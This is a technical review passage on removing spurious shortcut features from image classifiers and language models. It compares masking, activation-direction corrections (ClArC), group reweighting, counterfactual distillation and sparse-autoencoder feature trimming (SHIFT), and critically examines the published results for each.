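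The network's training images had contained no such squares. When Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half of the squares removed at random, its predictions became much more stable. Fine-tuning on masked portraits should likewise make a classifier less sensitive to holes. But the holes in the portraits follow the mouth, so unlike random squares, they may carry information about the class.

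A network retrained on masked images can learn to use the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Even if the mask covers the object, the mask's position still shows which side the object was on.

They express this with mutual information, written $I$. With $C$ for the class and a vertical bar for "given that one already knows",

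$$I(\hat{\mathbf{x}}; C) = I(C; \hat{\mathbf{x}} \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The left side is what the masked image reveals about the class. On the right, the first term is what the image adds once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add once the masked image is known. If the filling is a colour that appears nowhere else, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the subtracted term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

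Rong and colleagues report that this leakage is significant on real data for popular methods of ranking pixels by importance. Masks from these methods cover the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, so they can depend strongly on the class. A mask over the mouth probably reveals much less about whether a person is bald.

Leakage may also explain an odd result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). For three methods of ranking pixels by importance, a network retrained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The paper interprets this as a sign that the rankings missed the important pixels. But two of the three methods were integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which Rong and colleagues also examined, so the network may have used the masks to predict the class.

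In unlearning, the risk that the classifier learns the holes left by masking depends on how closely the pattern is tied to the class. A smile widens the mouth, so the holes in smiling portraits may be wider than the others. Xu and colleagues' smiling classifier still lost substantial accuracy, so the holes cannot have fully replaced the mouth as a cue. The horse photographs would be a worse case. If only they have the source tag, only they will have a hole in the corner after masking, and the classifier can learn that hole as a new shortcut.

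There are several ways to reduce the leakage:

- **Fill the hole less conspicuously.** Rong and colleagues estimate the missing pixels from their surroundings and add a little noise, which makes the mask hard to infer. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) likewise identifies filling with a fixed value as the source of the problem.
- **Cut holes in other images too.** If a fifth of the horse photographs lose a corner, the owner can cut the same corner from a fifth of the images in every other class. A cruder version, which *GOAR* describes under the name Eval-X, masks pixels at random with a probability of 50% during training.
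- **Leave the patches out.** A vision transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing. Jain and colleagues found that it then usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. This avoids strange fillings, but each remaining patch still carries its position, so a retrained transformer might learn from which positions are missing.

An easy way to test whether any of this is necessary is to train a small network to predict the class from the masks alone. If it does clearly better than always guessing the most common class, the holes contain information about the class. Xu and colleagues report no such test.

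### Scoring images along a direction

Xu and colleagues' algorithm works directly on the pixels. Pahde and colleagues first decide which images contain the artefact and then locate it within them. Their method needs a few confirmed examples, such as the images in a SpRAy cluster, and uses the classifier's activations.

They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it. Its weights form a direction $\mathbf{h}$ in activation space, known as a concept activation vector. The bias score of an image is its projection onto that direction:

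$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{h}^{\top} a(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $a(\mathbf{x})$ holds the highest activation of each filter in the chosen layer, regardless of its position in the image.

A reviewer then inspects the highest-scoring images that do not yet have an artefact label, corrects the labels, and fits the direction again, repeating these steps until the labels stop changing. The reviewer sees the images most likely to contain the artefact first, so they do not have to search the whole collection. A variant uses relevances for a particular class instead of activations, which helps when a feature is an artefact for one class but valid for another.

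Precision and recall measure how good such marking is. Precision is the share of marked images that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of images with the pattern that the marking finds. Both depend on where one cuts off the ranking. Average precision summarises the whole ranking by averaging the precision at each point where another image with the pattern appears. The table gives Pahde and colleagues' average precision for the direction and for the best single filter in the third of four blocks of a ResNet-50.

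| Artefact | Direction | Best single filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plaster beside a skin lesion | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle around a skin lesion (inserted) | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp on an endoscopy image (inserted) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker in a chest X-ray | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Raised brightness in a chest X-ray (inserted) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The direction does better every time in this layer, but in the last block a single filter reached 0.95 for pacemakers and the direction only 0.77. Using one filter, as Xu and colleagues do, can therefore work very well or badly, depending on the filter and the layer. Training the identifier to separate patterns may make its single filters more dependable, but nobody has measured this.

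The poor pacemaker filter also shows why the AUC is not enough, since its AUC was 0.94. If 50 of 1,000 images contain an artefact and 100 clean images score higher than all 50, the AUC is still 0.89, but the average precision is only 0.19, and a reviewer would have to go through 100 clean images before reaching one with an artefact.

Pahde and colleagues trained these directions on existing artefact labels or, for the inserted artefacts, on known ones. The figures therefore show how well the score works with a good set of examples, and it may do worse when it starts from a small cluster. But some of its apparent errors were correct. For both rulers and pacemakers, the highest-scoring images without an artefact label contained the artefact, which the original annotators had missed.

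### From a score to a mask

To locate the artefact, Pahde and colleagues trace the bias score back to the pixels. They multiply each activation by the matching entry of $\mathbf{h}$ and apply LRP to the result, which gives a heatmap of what raised the score. Otsu's method then turns the heatmap into a mask by choosing the threshold that best separates its values into a high and a low group. The method finds a threshold for any heatmap, even that of an image without the artefact, so it should be applied only to images already marked as containing one.

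They scored the masks by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the computed and true masks divided by the total area they cover. Identical masks score 1. For the inserted timestamps, the best layer of the ResNet-50 scored 0.68 and the best layer of a VGG-16 scored 0.60. For the black circle, no layer of either network scored above 0.16, because both networks responded to the circle's border rather than the black area around the lesion. The best layer for finding images with an artefact was not always the best for locating the artefact within them.

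A mask with a low score can still be useful. Pahde and colleagues also fed the masks to a correction method that penalises a network for being sensitive to the masked pixels, and measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. For the VGG-16 and the black circle, accuracy rose from 25% to 73% with both the computed and the true masks. The computed masks covered the border, which was the part the network used. For the ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with the computed masks and to 51% with the true ones.

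This result may not carry over to deleting pixels. A mask of the border would leave most of the black area visible, and fine-tuning could teach the network to use that instead. For deletion, the mask should cover everything a person would recognise as the artefact, as well as the part the network currently responds to. Artefacts such as raised brightness have no region to mask, although the bias score finds the affected images almost perfectly.

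### Marking images by description

Another way to find affected images is to have a model describe them in words. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which writes text about an image, so the patterns it finds come from these descriptions rather than from a classifier's activations.

For each training image $\mathbf{x}$, the model writes 16 descriptions. A CLIP model scores each description $c$ by how much better it fits its own image than the other images in the batch $B$:

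$$R(c, \mathbf{x}) = \log \frac{\exp(s(c, \mathbf{x})/\tau)}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}' \in B} \exp(s(c, \mathbf{x}')/\tau)}.$$

$s$ is now CLIP's similarity between a text and an image, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.07. In a batch of three images, a description with a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.25 and 0.20 to the other two scores −0.55. A vague description with a similarity of 0.30 to all three scores −1.10. Xiang and colleagues pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones and train the model to prefer the high-scoring ones, over ten rounds, using 1,300 unlabelled photographs of plants and animals.

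They then applied the model unchanged to 29,967 photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches appear beside benign lesions. Its descriptions included phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although they had given it no information about the patches. The classifier in this experiment was a simple probe that uses an image's similarity to each phrase to predict whether the lesion is malignant.

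Xiang and colleagues grouped the phrases into clusters and kept the ten that best identified the affected images. They took each image's highest score on any of these clusters and marked the images that scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of marked images matched the share of descriptions that mention a patch. Then they deleted the 6,463 marked images and retrained the probe.

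The marking had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. For every 1,000 images with a patch, it would find 834 and miss 166. It would also mark about 39 clean images by mistake.

Xiang and colleagues chose the ten clusters using labels that showed which images came from a source that photographed benign lesions with patches. They measured precision and recall with the same labels, which probably makes these rates somewhat optimistic. Someone reading the phrases might well have picked "orange circular marker" without any labels, but the experiment did not test this.

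To measure the effect on the probe, the researchers inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the probe had classified correctly. The patch caused errors in 74.9% of these images before the deletion and still did so in 59.9% afterwards.

The missed images are one likely reason. If the reported rates, including the recall of 83.4%, apply to the deleted images, about 7,400 images had patches and about 1,200 of them stayed in the training data. All of these show benign lesions, so a patch still perfectly predicted a benign lesion in the training data, though with fewer examples.

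Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to the patches. Nearly all of the deleted images were benign, and a probe trained on fewer benign lesions will tend to predict "malignant" more often, which alone could reduce errors on malignant images. Deleting the same number of benign images without patches would measure this effect, but Xiang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Descriptions have other limits as a way of marking instances. They cover only what the vision-language model can detect and describe, which may exclude a faint scanner artefact. They also include what is in the picture whether or not the classifier uses it. And they don't give the patch's location, so masking would need a separate step to find it.

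### Estimating what the marking missed

An owner without annotations can estimate precision by checking a sample of the marked images. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed images are scattered among all the unmarked ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images contain a patch and the marking has the precision and recall that Xiang and colleagues report. The 166 missed images would make up about 1.8% of the 9,127 unmarked ones, so a random sample of 300 unmarked images would contain only about five or six of them. The owner would learn that the marking missed some images but could not estimate recall precisely.

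A reviewer can find missed images faster by looking just below the threshold, or by marking the collection again with a different method and checking where the two disagree. Setting the threshold low and having a person reject the false alarms usually makes sense, because wrongly deleting 39 clean images from a large collection does little harm, while missing 166 images with the pattern can leave the model relying on the shortcut.

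## Fine-tuning an image classifier to drop the pattern

Xu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on the masked portraits using only the ordinary classification loss. To remove the mouth's influence, they rely on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else.

This could plausibly work because a classifier that depends on the mouth does badly on portraits without one, which pushes training towards parameters that use the rest of the face. The parts of the network that respond to mouths also respond to other things and change as the network adapts, so their response to mouths may fade over many steps.

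But nothing in the loss penalises that response. Suppose a very simple classifier computes the score $w_m a_m + w_r a_r$, where $a_m$ is an activation for the mouth and $a_r$ one for the rest of the face. It turns the score into a probability $p$ that the person is smiling, and the label $y$ is 1 or 0. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the mouth's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_m} = (p - y)\, a_m.$$

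If masking sets $a_m$ to zero, this gradient is zero for any label, so $w_m$ never changes. The classifier still gives the mouth the same weight as before fine-tuning when it classifies an unmasked portrait.

Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, but this is slow. With a common decay setting of 0.0001 and Xu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent takes about 6.9 million steps to halve an unused weight, or about 4,400 passes through CelebA's 202,599 portraits in batches of 128. In a deep network, forgetting therefore depends mostly on how far the mouth shares parameters with features still in use, and nobody chooses or measures this overlap beforehand.

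An owner could also mask the mouth in every new image before classifying it. The classifier then could not use the mouth, but its parameters might still contain the old response to it, and the identifier model would have to process every image.

### The baldness and smiling classifiers

Xu and colleagues plot the accuracy of their two CelebA classifiers during fine-tuning but give no numbers. As they had predicted, accuracy stays nearly level for baldness and falls markedly for smiling. They conclude that the method without annotations does almost as well as the one with them.

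The fall in the smiling curve is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues do not say whether they measured accuracy on masked or unaltered portraits. Even a classifier that had forgotten nothing would do worse on masked portraits, because the mouth is missing. A fall on unaltered portraits would be much better evidence of forgetting.

The learning rate may also have contributed. It was 200 times the rate used to train the baldness classifier in the experiments with annotations. Such large steps make forgetting more likely for any feature, not just mouths. A useful control would be to fine-tune the smiling classifier at the same rate on portraits with equally large holes elsewhere. If its accuracy fell just as far, the masks over the mouth would not be the cause.

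They could also have tested the masks directly by running the adversary network on the masked portraits to see how much information about the mouth was left. However, they report the adversary's accuracy only for the method with annotations.

Two other groups of experiments in the same paper provide little evidence about the annotation-free method. The tests on biased classifiers all used the adversary, which requires annotations. One of them removed the influence of open mouths from a baldness classifier. The mouth filter could have been used for this too, so the same test without annotations would have been easy to add.

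The other group concerned whole classes. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on every digit except three. They attacked it by trying to reconstruct what a class looks like (model inversion) and to tell whether certain images were in the training data (membership inference). After one pass of fine-tuning, threes were hard to reconstruct, and membership inference became less successful as fine-tuning continued.

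However, forgetting a class is easier than forgetting a feature. When no threes are left, every remaining image has some other label, so lowering the network's output for "three" always reduces the loss, and training pushes that output down at every step. Masking a mouth creates no such pressure, so success with the digits does not show that fine-tuning on masked portraits removes a feature.

### Adding the artefact to every class

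One way to create that pressure is to leave the pattern in the images and break its link with the class. Anders and colleagues do this with Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the pattern to images of all classes and continues training. In the simple classifier above, an image of another class now has $y = 0$ and a positive $a_m$, so the gradient is positive and each step lowers $w_m$.

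For a mark such as a watermark, the addition works like pasting. If $\mathbf{z}$ holds the pixels of the watermark and $\alpha$ is 0 where the watermark covers the image and 1 elsewhere, the new image is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \alpha \odot \mathbf{x} + (1 - \alpha) \odot \mathbf{z}.$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 give a partly transparent mark.

A pattern that nobody can paste may still have a direction in the activations. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbf{z}$ now be the average activation vector of images with the artefact. A-ClArC replaces the activation vector $a$ of an image by

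$$a' = a + \big(\mathbf{h}^{\top}(\mathbf{z} - a)\big)\,\mathbf{h}.$$

This change gives the image as much of the artefact as an average affected image has and leaves everything perpendicular to $\mathbf{h}$ unchanged. If $\mathbf{h}$ is (1, 0) and $\mathbf{z}$ is (5, 2), an image at (0.2, 3) moves to (5, 3). Anders and colleagues apply the change to a random share of the images and train only the layers after it, because $\mathbf{h}$ might stop representing the artefact if the earlier layers changed too.

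They first tested pasting on the networks that had learned to recognise one digit partly by its colour. When they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%. After further training with the colour in all classes, every network came close to its usual 99%.

The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 on 100 classes for ten passes, once for each artefact, and compared each version with a copy fine-tuned on unaltered images. When they pasted the artefact into every validation image, A-ClArC clearly helped against a jigsaw cutting pattern and against Chinese characters on cartons. It helped slightly against mannequin heads, and hardly at all against three small marks, including the watermark on garbage trucks, because the original network had not relied much on them.

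The version that works on activations did much better than the unaltered copy on all four artefacts that Anders and colleagues tried. But they used the same direction $\mathbf{h}$ to add the artefact to the validation images, so the scores show only that the network had become insensitive to $\mathbf{h}$. Relevance maps, a separate check, showed that the network relied less on the artefact in three of the four cases. The exception was the coloured patterns on ocarinas (small wind instruments), which they suspect $\mathbf{h}$ did not capture properly.

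### Removing or penalising a direction

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) uses the same formula with a different $\mathbf{z}$, the average activation vector of images without the artefact. Every image then has as much of the artefact as an average clean one. The formula is added to the network as a fixed layer, and in the simplest case the network is not trained further.

Anders and colleagues say that P-ClArC suppresses an artefact rather than truly unlearning it, because the network's weights don't change. The layers before the one P-ClArC inserts still detect the artefact. This may not matter to an owner who wants better predictions, but it probably matters to one who has promised to delete what the model learned.

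Removing a direction also removes part of anything that overlaps with it. Suppose the real evidence for a class lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier's weights point the same way. If the removed direction $\mathbf{h}$ is (1, 0), the first coordinate becomes fixed, and the classifier's response to this evidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of what it was. Pahde and colleagues give a medical example, in which a network represents the colour patterns of a melanoma together with natural variation in skin tone. P-ClArC also applies to all classes, so it would suppress water for lakes as well as for ducks.

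Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), as Delzer and Bender describe it, instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \Big( \nabla_a \big[\mathbf{m} \cdot \tilde{f}(a)\big] \cdot \mathbf{h} \Big)^2.$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathbf{m}$ has one entry per class. Setting an entry to zero leaves that class uncorrected, so an owner could penalise the use of water for ducks only. For a single linear output with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the gradient is $\mathbf{w}$ and the penalty is $\lambda(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h})^2$. With $\mathbf{w}$ = (2, 1) and $\mathbf{h}$ = (1, 0), the penalty equals $4\lambda$ and disappears only when the first weight reaches zero. The penalty therefore pushes that weight towards zero, which masking does not do.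 In a deep network, however, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes around each training image.

These methods all depend on how accurate $\mathbf{h}$ is. Besides the linear classifier that Pahde and colleagues used to mark images, there is a simpler estimate that copes better with noise. If $q$ is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} = \bar{a}_{q=1} - \bar{a}_{q=0}.$$

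Because $q$ has only two values, this is the difference between the two groups' average activations. All the images should come from the same class, since otherwise the difference would also contain evidence for the class.

Errors in marking the images shorten this difference without changing its direction if they are unrelated to anything else in the image. If the errors follow some other trait, such as a dark background, they change the direction, and the correction then suppresses that trait too.

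Having few examples is just as harmful. Suppose a layer has 512 units that vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only eight images contain the artefact. The random error in their average activation typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{512/8} = 8\sigma$. Unless the artefact shifts the activations by more than that, most of the estimated direction is noise.

### Balancing the groups

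Other methods group the images by class and by whether the artefact is present, which gives four groups when there are two classes. A classifier that relies on the artefact fails on the rare groups, such as smiling portraits without the watermark that usually accompanies a smile.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) draws the same number of images $n$ from every group and retrains only the last layer on them:

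$$\min_{W,\, \mathbf{b}} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in g} L\big(W a(\mathbf{x}_i) + \mathbf{b},\; y_i\big).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, and $a(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the activations just before the last layer. DFR assumes that the network has already learned the right features and merely gives the shortcut too much weight. The size of the smallest group limits $n$. Preferably, the images should not come from the network's training data.

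Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains all layers to lower the loss of the worst-performing group. In practice, it gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. Model owners normally use it to train a model from the start, but it can also correct an existing one.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new images for the rare groups. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's decision. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" because the watermark is darker but the mouth is unchanged, the teacher rejects the prediction. CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling", and the owner then fine-tunes the classifier on the enlarged set.

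CFKD needs no group labels and can work even when a rare group has no examples, but it requires extra computation and the teacher's time.

| Method | What discovery and marking have to supply |
|---|---|
| Masking | The region of the pattern in every affected image |
| A-ClArC on pixels | A clean copy of the mark and a rough idea of how often it occurs |
| A-ClArC on activations, P-ClArC | Images of one class with and without the pattern, and a layer in which it has a clear direction |
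| RR-ClArC | The same, and the classes for which the pattern is misleading if it is valid for others |
| DFR | Enough images from every group, preferably unused in training |
| Group DRO | The group of every training image |
| CFKD | No labels in advance, but a teacher who can judge altered images |

### What happens when the labels come from discovery

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods, leaving out masking and A-ClArC. They ran the methods that need group labels with both true labels and SpRAy labels to measure how much less effective a correction is when nobody has annotated the artefact.

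They used five collections of images, each with two classes and one known shortcut:

- **Squares:** artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** portraits with an added watermark whose opacity is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Blond:** portraits in which the person's sex is the shortcut for hair colour.
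- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a naturally occurring shortcut for the stage of growth.

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the shortcut and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values, and 98% of the other class has the same value. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, including 117 in its smallest group.

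On each version, they trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters and applied every method to that network. They scored the results by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies in the four groups. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. On symmetric Squares, for example, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but on test images its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

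SpRAy gave nearly perfect labels for Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 unsmiling portraits in the group with an opaque watermark, but only 6 belonged there. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it mislabelled about a third of the healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for the four other versions.

Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced them, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images by the similarity of their relevance maps and outlined the clusters by hand, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Sometimes the clusters followed a different pattern. In Camelyon17, the clusters separated out images with a black bar, which happened to occur only in healthy tissue, and in CelebA Blond they separated images by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts too, but there were no labels to test them with.

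The table gives average group accuracy on test images in per cent, with true labels first and SpRAy labels second. CFKD uses neither.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
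| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five rows, switching to SpRAy labels reduced the gain over the uncorrected network from 5.9 to 2.0 percentage points for DFR, from 7.3 to 6.5 for Group DRO, from 13.9 to 10.7 for P-ClArC, and from 15.4 to 12.1 for RR-ClArC. These averages understate how much of the gain is lost without annotations, because they leave out the four versions for which SpRAy gave no usable labels.

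Averages can also hide harm to a single group. On Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 42.1% of its worst group correctly. With true labels, Group DRO raised this to 75.6% and P-ClArC to 65.3%. With SpRAy labels, Group DRO lowered it to 38.6% and P-ClArC to 32.2%.

Individual entries in the table are unreliable, however. On asymmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about 7 of the 1,000 images, yet P-ClArC scored nine points lower than with true labels. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy made about three errors, yet RR-ClArC scored seven points higher than with true labels. Differences of this size can evidently arise by chance, so only the largest drops, such as RR-ClArC's 11 points on Follicles, are likely to come from wrong labels.

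DFR also did poorly because its fine-tuning images came from the network's own training data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained ten points with true labels. Images held back from training would probably have helped elsewhere too, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data.

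CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. It was also the only method to help much on CelebA Blond. On the asymmetric version, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method passed 78.6%. It had no effect on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

CFKD had one advantage in the comparison because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. With four altered images for each of 1,000 originals, a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images, far more work than labelling the originals once. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

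### Choosing a model with too few rare images

Most of these methods have settings, such as the layer, the penalty strength and the number of passes. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has two validation images, the result on one of them changes that average by 12.5 points.

If a rare group has two validation images, a model that classifies half of the group correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get both right. A large search is therefore likely to end with a model that scored well by luck.

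For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, correcting right after the first layer worked best on the validation images, but correcting after the sixth gave the best test results. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with true labels, and would have scored 81.1% with the same settings but a different estimate of the direction.

Wrong labels make the choice of model even less reliable. RR-ClArC dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% on Smiling because the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice, not because the direction was bad. The model that ranked twelfth on those images did about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, so the SpRAy labels had been good enough to correct the network. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

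Group DRO and DFR have few settings to tune. Delzer and Bender think this made a lucky choice of settings less likely and helped Group DRO in particular to give steadier results. RR-ClArC did better when its settings were chosen well, but small changes to them could alter its results drastically, and settings that worked on one dataset often failed on another.

### Which correction to use

For a mark that can be cut out and pasted, A-ClArC on pixels is a good first choice because it works even when the marking is incomplete. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, pasting coloured patches onto malignant lesions would have weakened the link between patches and benign lesions, even for patches that the marking missed. The owner should paste the mark about as often as it occurs in the affected class, because pasting it more often would make it a sign of the other classes.

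Masking suits a request to remove a pattern for privacy, when the owner should not keep training on it. Otherwise, the owner can fill some of the masked areas with the same part of a randomly chosen image, such as another person's mouth. If the classifier relies on the mouth, it then makes errors that the loss penalises. Yang and colleagues' shuffling method uses the same idea.

A colour cast or a change in brightness needs a correction along a direction. P-ClArC is the one to try first, because Delzer and Bender could fine-tune with it in only a minute or two, and it improved average group accuracy in every test, even with SpRAy labels. RR-ClArC can do better, but it needs a longer search and enough validation images to guide it. If the pattern is valid for some classes, RR-ClArC's class-by-class penalty is worth the extra work.

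DFR makes sense when the owner has images the network has not trained on, about a hundred from every group. With only a handful, it may change nothing. If no image breaks the link between the artefact and the class, DFR and Group DRO cannot work, and the owner has to create such images by pasting or with CFKD.

Whatever the method, an owner who can label only a few images by hand should probably label images in the validation set. With 2 images in a rare group, the standard error of the group's accuracy can be as high as 35 percentage points, and with 50 it is at most about 7. If the owner can't get even 50, it is safer to fix the settings in advance than to search for the best ones.

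## Applying the procedure to language models

In a language model, the pattern to remove is usually a topic, a writing style or a persona (a character whose voice the model writes in). These are attribute features, so they have no region to mask. Someone could delete "she" and "her" from a biography, but a malicious tone runs through a whole answer, so deleting every word that contributes to it would leave very little text. Researchers therefore leave the text alone and remove the pattern from the activations or from the gradients used to update the model.

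An image classifier has usually learned its shortcut before its owner looks for it. Several methods for language models start before someone fine-tunes a general model on a small specialised dataset, and aim to prevent the model from learning the unwanted pattern.

### Trimming latents from a profession classifier

An early case still involves an ordinary classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on activations from the language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly and DFR and Group DRO could not help.

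SHIFT has four steps.

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into latents, and estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss. If $m(x)$ is the loss on text $x$ and $a$ is the latent's activation, the effect is $m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$. Running the model once per latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. An estimate from a single gradient was too low in the earliest layers.
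2. Have a person inspect every latent with a large effect. The inspector sees the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is off.
3. Set the latents that have nothing to do with the task to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those latents still at zero.

The first step left 67 latents. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the gender column, 50% is ideal because the classifier's output then does not predict gender.

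| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 single units chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The training set was still completely confounded, but the classifier could no longer use the gender latents, so it had to rely on what remained. Choosing the latents by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure on the model's individual units and gave up because almost none of them were interpretable.

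They present SHIFT as a way to remove a signal without knowing in advance what it is. But in this experiment, the people judging the latents had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone who did not know would probably still notice dozens of latents for female-associated words, but might miss a less familiar signal. The autoencoders also left out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect that part.

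Inspecting 67 latents is feasible, but a larger model may have many more. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography task with a different first step, which trains a sparse linear classifier on the latents and ranks them by the size of their classifier weights. This needs fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models, but a person still has to identify those related to gender.

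### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Because the biographies come with gender labels, researchers could automate SHIFT and use it to compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) proposes replacing the human inspector with either another language model or a probe trained to predict gender. With the probe, researchers identify the latents that contribute most to its predictions.

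SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for autoencoders, uses the probe in a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the score as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ the accuracy of a classifier that never had the bias. A score of 0 means that the removal recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. By this formula, the profession accuracies in the table give SHIFT a score of 26.6/31.1, or 0.86, without further training.

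Recent automated scores are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a published autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.174 with 10 latents removed and 0.351 with 500. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 0.86 from Marks and colleagues, who removed latents at several points in every layer of a much smaller model. Still, the gap suggests that removing latents from a single layer leaves most of the bias in place.

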